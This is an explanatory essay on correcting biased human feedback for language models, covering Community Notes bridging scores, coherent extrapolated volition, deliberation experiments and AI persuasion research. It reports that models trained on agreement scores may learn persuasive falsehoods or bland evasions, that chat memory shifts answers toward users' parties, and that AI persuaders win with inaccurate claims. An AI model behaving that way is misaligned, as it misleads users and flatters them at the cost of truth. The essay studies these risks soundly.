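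Perceived slant can depend on the measure and the model version. In Hall's results from late summer 2025, people saw Grok as the most left-leaning of the major models. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead compared how many liberals and conservatives approved of each answer, using 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 people. It found that Grok was the only model whose default answers did not lean liberal overall.

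### Scoring by agreement across a divide

The best-known technical remedy is the scoring method behind Community Notes, known as bridging. It favours notes that people rate highly even though they usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, predict each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The general level, μ, is how favourable ratings are overall. The rater's leniency, i_u, is how much more generous this person is than the average rater, and i_n is the quality of the note. The last term, the match between the rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's viewpoint, f_n, raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

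The program searches for the values that best predict all the ratings at once, without using labels for who is on which side. It assigns similar viewpoints to people who rate the same notes alike. Only the quality term counts as the note's score. In the original version, the public saw a note only if it scored at least 0.40, and a score of −0.08 or less marked it as unhelpful.

For example, suppose 80 left-wing raters (f_u = −1) and 20 right-wing raters (f_u = 1) judge two notes. The general level is 0.2 and everyone has a leniency of zero. The left loves the first note and the right dislikes it, while both sides find the second moderately helpful:

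| Note | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Average of all 100 | Quality (i_n) | Viewpoint (f_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.35 | −0.45 |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |

For the partisan note, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 1.0 on the left and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.1 on the right, matching the ratings exactly. A plain average would favour the partisan note because the left has more raters. Bridging attributes much of that support to viewpoint, so only the moderate note passes the 0.40 threshold.

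The table leaves out a penalty that discourages the program from using large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on quality as on viewpoint, so the program explains support by viewpoint where it can. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes a version in which the penalty on quality works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that give the note no credit. With these penalties, the two scores fall to about 0.31 and 0.44, and the moderate note still passes. If only the left-wing raters had seen the partisan note, its quality score would be about 0.13, because the program would attribute five-sixths of their enthusiasm to viewpoint.

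Laprevotte points out that the imaginary ratings can also make a note lose its place because of a supporting rating. If the moderate note's ratings arrived gradually, its score would just reach 0.40 after 36 of them. The next person might also rate it "helpful", but if the formula had already predicted a rating of 0.7 from that person's leniency and the note's and person's viewpoints alone, the rating would add only 0.3 of credit. That is less than the 0.40 the note needs on average, so its score would drop to 0.398.

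### How well it has worked

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes on Twitter users from outside the programme. People who saw high-scoring notes were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey, the reduction was 41 per cent for notes selected by bridging and 22 per cent for notes that at least 84 per cent of raters had called helpful. The researchers used that survey to choose their method, so the 41 per cent figure may overstate bridging's effect.

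The evidence on accuracy is good but narrow. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate.

The system is also slow and publishes few notes. According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9 per cent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared, and Meta has published 6 per cent under a similar system. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite evidence that a note added within 12 hours roughly halves reposts, while one added after about 48 hours reduces them by less than 10 per cent.

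A developer training a language model can wait a day for a score but would struggle to collect enough ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had failed only the quality threshold. A third of them were rated well enough on average but had too few ratings. Preference datasets seldom have dozens of votes on the same pair of answers, let alone votes from people whose viewpoints the developer can estimate.

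The developer also has to avoid rewarding raters for conformity. In September 2022, Community Notes began to require new contributors to match the final verdicts on notes often enough before they could write their own. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and the correlation between viewpoint match and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers think many raters were trying to guess the verdict, although the changes could also mean that people became fairer. Existing raters changed more than newcomers did, which supports the researchers' explanation. They suggest giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, even if they consistently disagree with the majority.

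### Training a language model on the score

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes training language models on these ratings through "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a new note. A program would then calculate a quality score from those predicted ratings, and training would push the language model towards notes with high scores. This method doesn't require anyone to decide which raters made a mistake, unlike that of Horter and colleagues, which discounts individual labels that look biased.

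Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to write notes that are persuasive but false, or so bland that nobody objects to them. They suggest countering the first risk by giving raters AI help, such as a debate about the note's merits, and the second by also rewarding novelty.

The toll campaigner's question shows why blandness matters. Suppose the viewpoint scale separates supporters of the toll from opponents, who are equally numerous, and the general level is again 0.2:

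| Answer | Average rating, supporters | Average rating, opponents | Quality | Share after training with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The toll cut traffic | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 11% |
| The toll did not cut traffic | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 11% |
| It is too early to tell | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 79% |

The last column assumes that the language model initially gave each answer equally often. Bridging removes the advantage that the campaigner gave her own side, but it gives the accurate second answer no advantage over the first. The model learns to say that it is too early to tell, which is false because the traffic records are clear.

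### Modelling groups separately, or choosing a panel

A developer could instead keep each group's judgements separate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work in which models that preserved individual raters' views did better on subjective tasks than models trained on majority votes. Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, describe a lightweight way to fit a model to a particular annotator's idea of what counts as left, centre or right. They leave the language model unchanged and train a small correction to its final scores. Using labels for a fifth of the examples, they raised accuracy on a set of political tweets from about 45 to 66 per cent for one model and from 47 to 67 per cent for another. But they tested the method against the dataset's own labels, not against several annotators who disagreed, so this is weak evidence that it can represent rival viewpoints.

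Separate models also leave open which group's judgement to use. Giving each user their own side's model may be another form of sycophancy. A mild version of this already exists. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with and without the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, though nobody had designed the system to take sides. The shift is small and the analysis is preliminary.

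A developer who chooses a panel has to state openly whose judgement counts. In jury learning, a method from Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, the developer specifies the make-up of a jury and a model predicts how its members would vote. Laprevotte cites studies in which small, politically balanced crowds were as accurate as professional fact-checkers, which is encouraging for such panels.

In a simple case like the first example, bridging amounts to a balanced panel whose sides the program infers. A panel with equal weight for left and right would give the partisan note 0.55 and the moderate one 0.70, which are exactly their quality scores plus the general level of 0.2.

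A note can also get a high score without approval from both sides. A note with average ratings of 1.0 from the left and 0.45 from the right would get a quality score of 0.525 before penalties, higher than the moderate note's 0.50, though Community Notes applies further checks before publishing anything. A developer who wants approval from both sides could rank answers by the lower of the two averages, which would put the moderate note first, but this would also let either side block an answer by rating it harshly.

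### Checking facts and leaving values to raters

Another approach is to separate an answer's factual claims from its moral arguments, instead of dividing up the raters. An answer about the death penalty might state how murder rates differ between states and argue that everyone deserves a second chance. A developer can check the murder rates against records and ask raters from both sides to judge only whether the answer treats the moral arguments fairly.

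Feedback about slant can conflict with accuracy. Hall told Harrison that what people see as neutral may not match what is factually correct. In *AI's Political Architecture* he recommends that models set out the competing views when a question turns on values, but state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. He gives the example of Google's Gemini, which in 2024 declined to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's tweets. A rule that always rewarded balance would encourage such answers.

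Hall concedes that deciding which factual questions are settled is enormously difficult. People with a stake in a question will also try to influence how a developer classifies it. Supporters of a road toll might argue that "Did the toll work?" is a question about values, since the answer depends on what the toll was for, while opponents might call it a factual question about traffic.

Checking each claim also misses slant that comes from the choice of claims. In the ChatGPT study, two AI judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The partisan differences seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, not from their sources or tone. Every sentence in such an answer could pass a fact-check, so raters from both sides would still have to identify what it left out.

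### When agreement is a poor guide

Bridging can't correct a falsehood that both sides believe, such as the common mistake in the Linda problem. If left and right both rate a false note 0.7, it gets the same score as the moderate note. A true note that contradicts the shared belief might get 0.3 from each, for a quality score of only 0.1. The accuracy of notes about vaccines is little evidence that bridging can handle shared errors, because people disagree about vaccines and so have a reason to look for mistakes.

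An accurate note can also fail if one side rejects it. The formula would have treated the partisan note in the first example the same way even if it had been entirely accurate. The divide need not be between left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second, largely separate division, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 per cent of those nearest the middle of this second scale, but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest from the middle.

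Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. Their quality scores were low whether the model used one scale or two, so adding a second scale would not be enough to get them published. But a true note that relies on official statistics could plausibly fail because people who distrust officials rate it poorly.

A single scale can also make one faction's support look like broad agreement. Supporters of a bridge toll might include left-wing cyclists and right-wing residents of the streets near the bridge. If the program has data only on their national politics, they look like people who usually disagree, and an answer that flatters them all gets a high quality score.

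Finally, the formula treats a real difference in values as slant. Sap and colleagues found that people who value tradition took more offence at swearing. Swearing may simply bother them more, so they were probably not misreading the posts. The formula would give a post full of swearing a moderate bridging score for offensiveness and put the rest of the disagreement into the viewpoint term. A developer who needs one rule for everybody might accept that, but one whose users can choose their own settings should keep the viewpoint term, because it helps predict who will be offended.

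### Finding out which failure is common

Helpfulness ratings cannot show how often each of these failures happens, because they don't record whether a note is true, and people would rate a false note highly if they all believed it. Laprevotte's proposed remedy for the delays has the same limitation, because both the remedy and its test rely on ratings. It would publish a note once its ratings were at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X had already published. In a replay of past data, this added 35,945 notes, which a sample of the wider population rated about as highly as the notes that only X's system had published.

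A developer would need a sample of claims, from both published and unpublished notes, whose truth someone could establish without relying on the ratings. Each failure would leave a different pattern:

| Failure | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A shared falsehood survives | False claims with high quality scores and viewpoints near zero |
| One side suppresses a truth | True claims with low quality scores and viewpoints far from zero |
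| A difference in values looks like slant | Ratings that still differ between people who agree on the facts |

The notes that Andreou and Sirivianos found at the far end of the second scale would be a good place to look for suppressed truths. Checking a random sample of 200 unpublished ones would give an estimate of the share that are accurate, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The checkers should not know how people rated the notes, and should include some who trust official sources and some who don't. Shared falsehoods are harder to find because the checkers may believe them too. The best test cases are questions that people answered before anyone knew the result, such as how much traffic there would be the following year.

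The developer could look for differences in values by first asking raters what they believe about the facts, then comparing only raters who agree on them. Suppose supporters and opponents of the toll all accept that traffic did not fall, but still disagree about whether an answer describes the toll fairly. A mistaken belief about traffic can't explain that disagreement, and averaging their ratings might discard information about what each side cares about.

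## Would careful reflection settle which judgements were errors?

When raters agree on the traffic figures but not on whether an answer treats the toll fairly, no record can show which of them is mistaken. Most plans for correcting feedback handle such cases using reflective preferences, treating a judgement as an error if the rater would drop it after reflection and as an expression of her values if she would keep it. This standard doesn't depend on the developer's own opinions, provided that reflection would bring the rater to a definite conclusion and someone can find out what it is.

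### Asking a better-informed self

In the 1970s the economist John Harsanyi argued that morality should take account of people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He also excluded sadism, envy and other antisocial preferences, so he didn't rely on information and careful reasoning alone.

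But a fully informed person may have different needs from the actual person. A visitor to a city needs a map, for example, while someone who knew every street would not. Ideal-adviser theories avoid this problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to do. In a 1986 paper, the philosopher Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

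Lonnie's case is easy because Lonnie and his fully informed self both want him to feel better. Joe's choice between cake and fruit is harder because full information may not settle it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea from one person to humanity while looking for a first goal to give an extremely powerful AI. In the essay's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A and his volition is B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".

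The wish to be a better person matters most for motivated belief. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by the plan if he had less hatred.

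This correction relies on Fred's own wish to hate less. The toll campaigner's click could likewise count as an error if she wants to be someone who faces the facts about her campaign. If she would rather be someone who never deserts her friends, the same procedure might make her more loyal.

Yudkowsky describes several ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. Its distance is large if the result would be hard to explain to the person's present self, and its spread is large if the result is unpredictable. It is muddled if the person's wishes contradict each other. Fred's would be muddled if he refused even to consider that box A might be empty, but would be indignant to find it empty. Many motivated believers probably fit that description.

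Different people's wishes must also cohere, which means that after extrapolation many people strongly agree, their wishes are neither muddled nor spread out, and no strong disagreement counters them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if we rate strength from 0 to 10, 10 people at strength 8 add up to 80, while 60 people at strength 1 add up to 60. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where people's wishes diverged, it would leave their options open, and if it could predict too little, it would stop instead of guessing.

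Before publishing, Yudkowsky had begun to doubt whether these rules belonged in the first version of the system, whose main purpose would be to work out what system people want. The essay describes a goal but doesn't explain how to build a system that pursues it.

### The order of the arguments

The arguments people hear first may change how they judge later ones. Suppose someone's view of road tolls is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. She accepts an argument only if its conclusion is within 4 points of her current view, and then she moves halfway towards it. One argument concludes at 9 and another at 1. If she hears the argument for 9 first, she moves to 7 and then dismisses the other, because 1 is now 6 points away. In the opposite order, she ends up at 3. Going over the arguments again doesn't remove the effect of the order, because from 7 she accepts only the argument for 9 and moves to 8.

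Little and Nunnari's experiment with assigned sides is evidence that order can matter for real people too.

Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different stable endpoints, and is content with any that would give people a good world to live in. A commenter on the forum post *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* denies that all human values would converge after reflection. Several good endpoints may be enough for a civilisation, but a developer would still not know whether a label was mistaken if the rater would reject it after one course of reflection and endorse it after another.

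A developer could vary the order in which people consider arguments and count a judgement as an error only if people abandon it in every order. People would probably abandon the usual answer to the Linda problem however they learned about probability, so it would count as an error. Many judgements about fairness would remain undecided.

Longer reflection might settle whether more of these judgements were errors, but it might also change people so much that they seem like different people. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game could die out. If enough study would turn the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, it isn't obvious that the scientist's wishes should count as the hunter-gatherer's own.

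### People who reflect for other reasons, or refuse to

These plans assume that people reflect in order to find out what is right. Wei Dai argues that morality is in large part a status game, in which people espouse values to gain status. People seldom discuss this, because admitting to such a motive would lower their status. More time and knowledge might only make them better at the game. Reflection would then lead people to support tolls in a town that admired toll campaigners and to oppose them in a town that despised those campaigners.

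Yudkowsky deliberately includes people's influence on one another in his procedure, because nobody develops normally "in a padded cell", and expects it to leave out only the influences people wouldn't want to count. The procedure therefore doesn't rely on private reflection, though that might reveal people's real values if status affects which values they profess more than which ones they have. People may also admire careful reasoning because their friends do. This needn't make their reasoning worse, especially if they gain status by finding each other's mistakes. Wei Dai thinks a solution requires an account of the right way to reflect that is convincing enough for everyone to accept, which nobody has yet.

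A fanatic might agree that ten years of open-minded study would destroy his faith, and take this as a reason to avoid the study. Yudkowsky's procedure extrapolates people as they wish to be extrapolated, so if the fanatic wants it to leave out his doubts, he will end up with the belief he started with. A designer who puts the doubts back in has replaced the fanatic's standard of good reflection with a different one.

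Yudkowsky answers with a thought experiment about terrorists who are building a powerful AI but are cautious enough to fear they have got something wrong. They ask what they would advise an atheist in the same position to do. He would ignore advice to follow their scripture, so they advise him to find out what all of humanity would want if it knew more. They then have a reason to take their own advice, and may expect everyone to end up sharing their religion. The argument could persuade believers who worry about being mistaken, but not fanatics, who have no such worry.

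Excluding fanatics wouldn't be simple either, because people recognise fanaticism more easily in their opponents than in themselves. The United States presented itself as a defender of freedom while supporting the Indonesian army's anti-communist massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. Americans could later read the declassified documents and condemn what their government had done. That is a reason to put more trust in institutions where outsiders can challenge a verdict than in anyone's confidence in their own rationality.

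### Explaining a value away

Reflection can include learning where our values came from. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection gave us values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learned that someone had given you this pill, your belief could still be true by coincidence, but you would no longer be justified in holding it.

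This argument could give the campaigner a reason to discount her loyalty, since loyalty probably helped our ancestors keep their allies. But a sense of fairness probably helped them cooperate, so the argument could count against fairness too. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that it undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence, while Richard Joyce's version applies to all moral values. Dale and Saad also consider an extreme version, in which our values are "deeply, universally, and irremediably mistaken". In that case, reflection couldn't repair them, because we would have to use the same discredited values to decide how to reflect.

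Dale and Saad think the arguments against all values are arguably the least plausible, since rejecting an argument may be more reasonable than giving up most of what one believes. The philosopher Sharon Street offers another response, that moral facts depend on our attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. On this view, evolution helped determine what is right for us instead of leading us away from it. A reply to the forum post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* similarly treats evolution as the well-understood source of human values. But if an evolutionary origin doesn't count against a value, there is as much reason to count the campaigner's loyalty as there is to count her curiosity.

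None of this affects the traffic figures, because the same number of cars would have crossed the bridge wherever people's values came from. For values, Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach. In the usual version, rival moral views get influence in proportion to how credible they are, so a contested debunking argument would reduce a value's influence without eliminating it.

### Does discussion bring people together?

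Nobody can observe ideal reflection, but researchers have given people better information and more time, then recorded what happened. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 when 523 American voters discussed national policy. The voters read arguments for and against each proposal, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed. They never voted in front of the group, and they gave their final views in a confidential questionnaire. A control group of 844 people stayed at home and answered the same questions.

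The organisers chose these conditions partly to counter motivated reasoning. They wanted people to aim for accuracy and to hear the other side properly, perhaps for the first time. Republicans and Democrats started out sharply divided on 26 proposals, and their average positions moved closer together on 20 of them, as Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* Here are three of the 26, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour):

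| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| A Green New Deal | 3.5 → 2.96 | 8.1 → 7.94 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

On refugees and childhood arrivals, both parties moved in the same direction, and Republicans moved further. On the Green New Deal, both became slightly less favourable and the gap between them grew a little, though not significantly. Information alone would probably not have had these effects, because in earlier events of this kind, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

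Ten months later, participants had moved much of the way back, and the remaining change no longer clearly differed from the control group's. Yet a year after the weekend, they preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this gap to a lasting rise in political engagement.

A developer looking for these people's reflective preferences would have to choose between their views on the last day and their views ten months later. Fishkin and colleagues prefer the last day, when the arguments were fresh, and attribute the reversal to fading memories, familiar company and new events. That is plausible, but some participants may also have reconsidered.

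AI can make group discussion much quicker. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a system that looks for common ground among people who write down their opinions. It drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and returns the winner of this simulated election. The members then criticise the statement and the system revises it. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

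The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. More than 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided after the mediation, but people who only shared their opinions were not. However, the system searches for statements that people will endorse, and a group can endorse a shared error. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a related criticism by the researcher Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with the freedom of discussion that makes deliberation valuable.

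### Reflection or persuasion?

Someone may change her mind after a discussion because she met a good persuader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued by text for assigned positions on ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the questions, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Of the people who began opposed to a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

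The AI systems seem to have won by making many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot. When more of the claims were false, people were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up. A rater's feeling that she now understands a question better is therefore poor evidence that she does.

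A developer also cannot recognise reflection by how long its effects last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The changes in policy views after the weekend in Dallas had also largely disappeared by then.

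A better test is whether a rater's conclusion depends on which side her adviser argues. Suppose she starts at 50 and an AI can move her 12.9 points in either direction. She will end up at 62.9 or 37.1 depending on the AI's instructions, which account for the whole 25.8-point difference. If she would end up near 60 whichever side the AI took, the change is more likely to reflect her own assessment of the arguments. A developer can't send one person through the same conversation twice, but can randomly assign opposite advisers to raters with similar starting views. Hearing both sides, as in debate training, should reduce the dependence on any one adviser, as long as neither side has a much more persuasive advocate.

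### Who may overrule a judgement?

Even if we could reliably predict what the campaigner would think after reflection, it might still be wrong to act on that prediction against what she says now. Yudkowsky treats people and powerful AI systems differently. He thinks other people should accept Fred's answer if he says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", because we predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. But in his view, a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish, then granted it because he insisted, would not have helped him.

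Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge for an AI that acts on behalf of humanity. This tolerant, broad-minded person would look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. The programmers could also shut the system down before its final launch, but they could not steer it towards results they liked. These vetoes protect against disasters but could also block moral progress. Yudkowsky points out that if Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

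Minorities would have less protection. Yudkowsky concedes that, even after extrapolation, 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refuses to rule this out with a list of rights, because that would impose the programmers' morality on everyone and because he expects that at least three in ten of the rights he chose would be wrong. Someone in the 20 per cent might reasonably prefer a flawed list to no list.

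Another safeguard is to ask people later whether they endorse a correction. This would catch clumsy corrections but not skilful manipulation, since people often approve of the change after an AI has changed their minds. Their approval would be stronger evidence if they had agreed to the process beforehand, had heard the other side, and still approved months later. Agreeing beforehand might also make a correction easier to accept, as committing in advance did in Lilley and Wheaton's experiment.

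A right to refuse correction is easiest to defend when the refusal affects nobody else. Dale and Saad suggest that it may be fine to align a personal assistant with its owner's preferences if it can significantly affect only the owner, but they reject this for systems that could shape humanity's future. A model trained on many people's feedback falls between these cases. The campaigner can reasonably refuse to let her own chatbot lecture her about the toll, but she has no right to have it tell her neighbours that traffic fell. If the developer overrules her click, it should tell her so that she can object.
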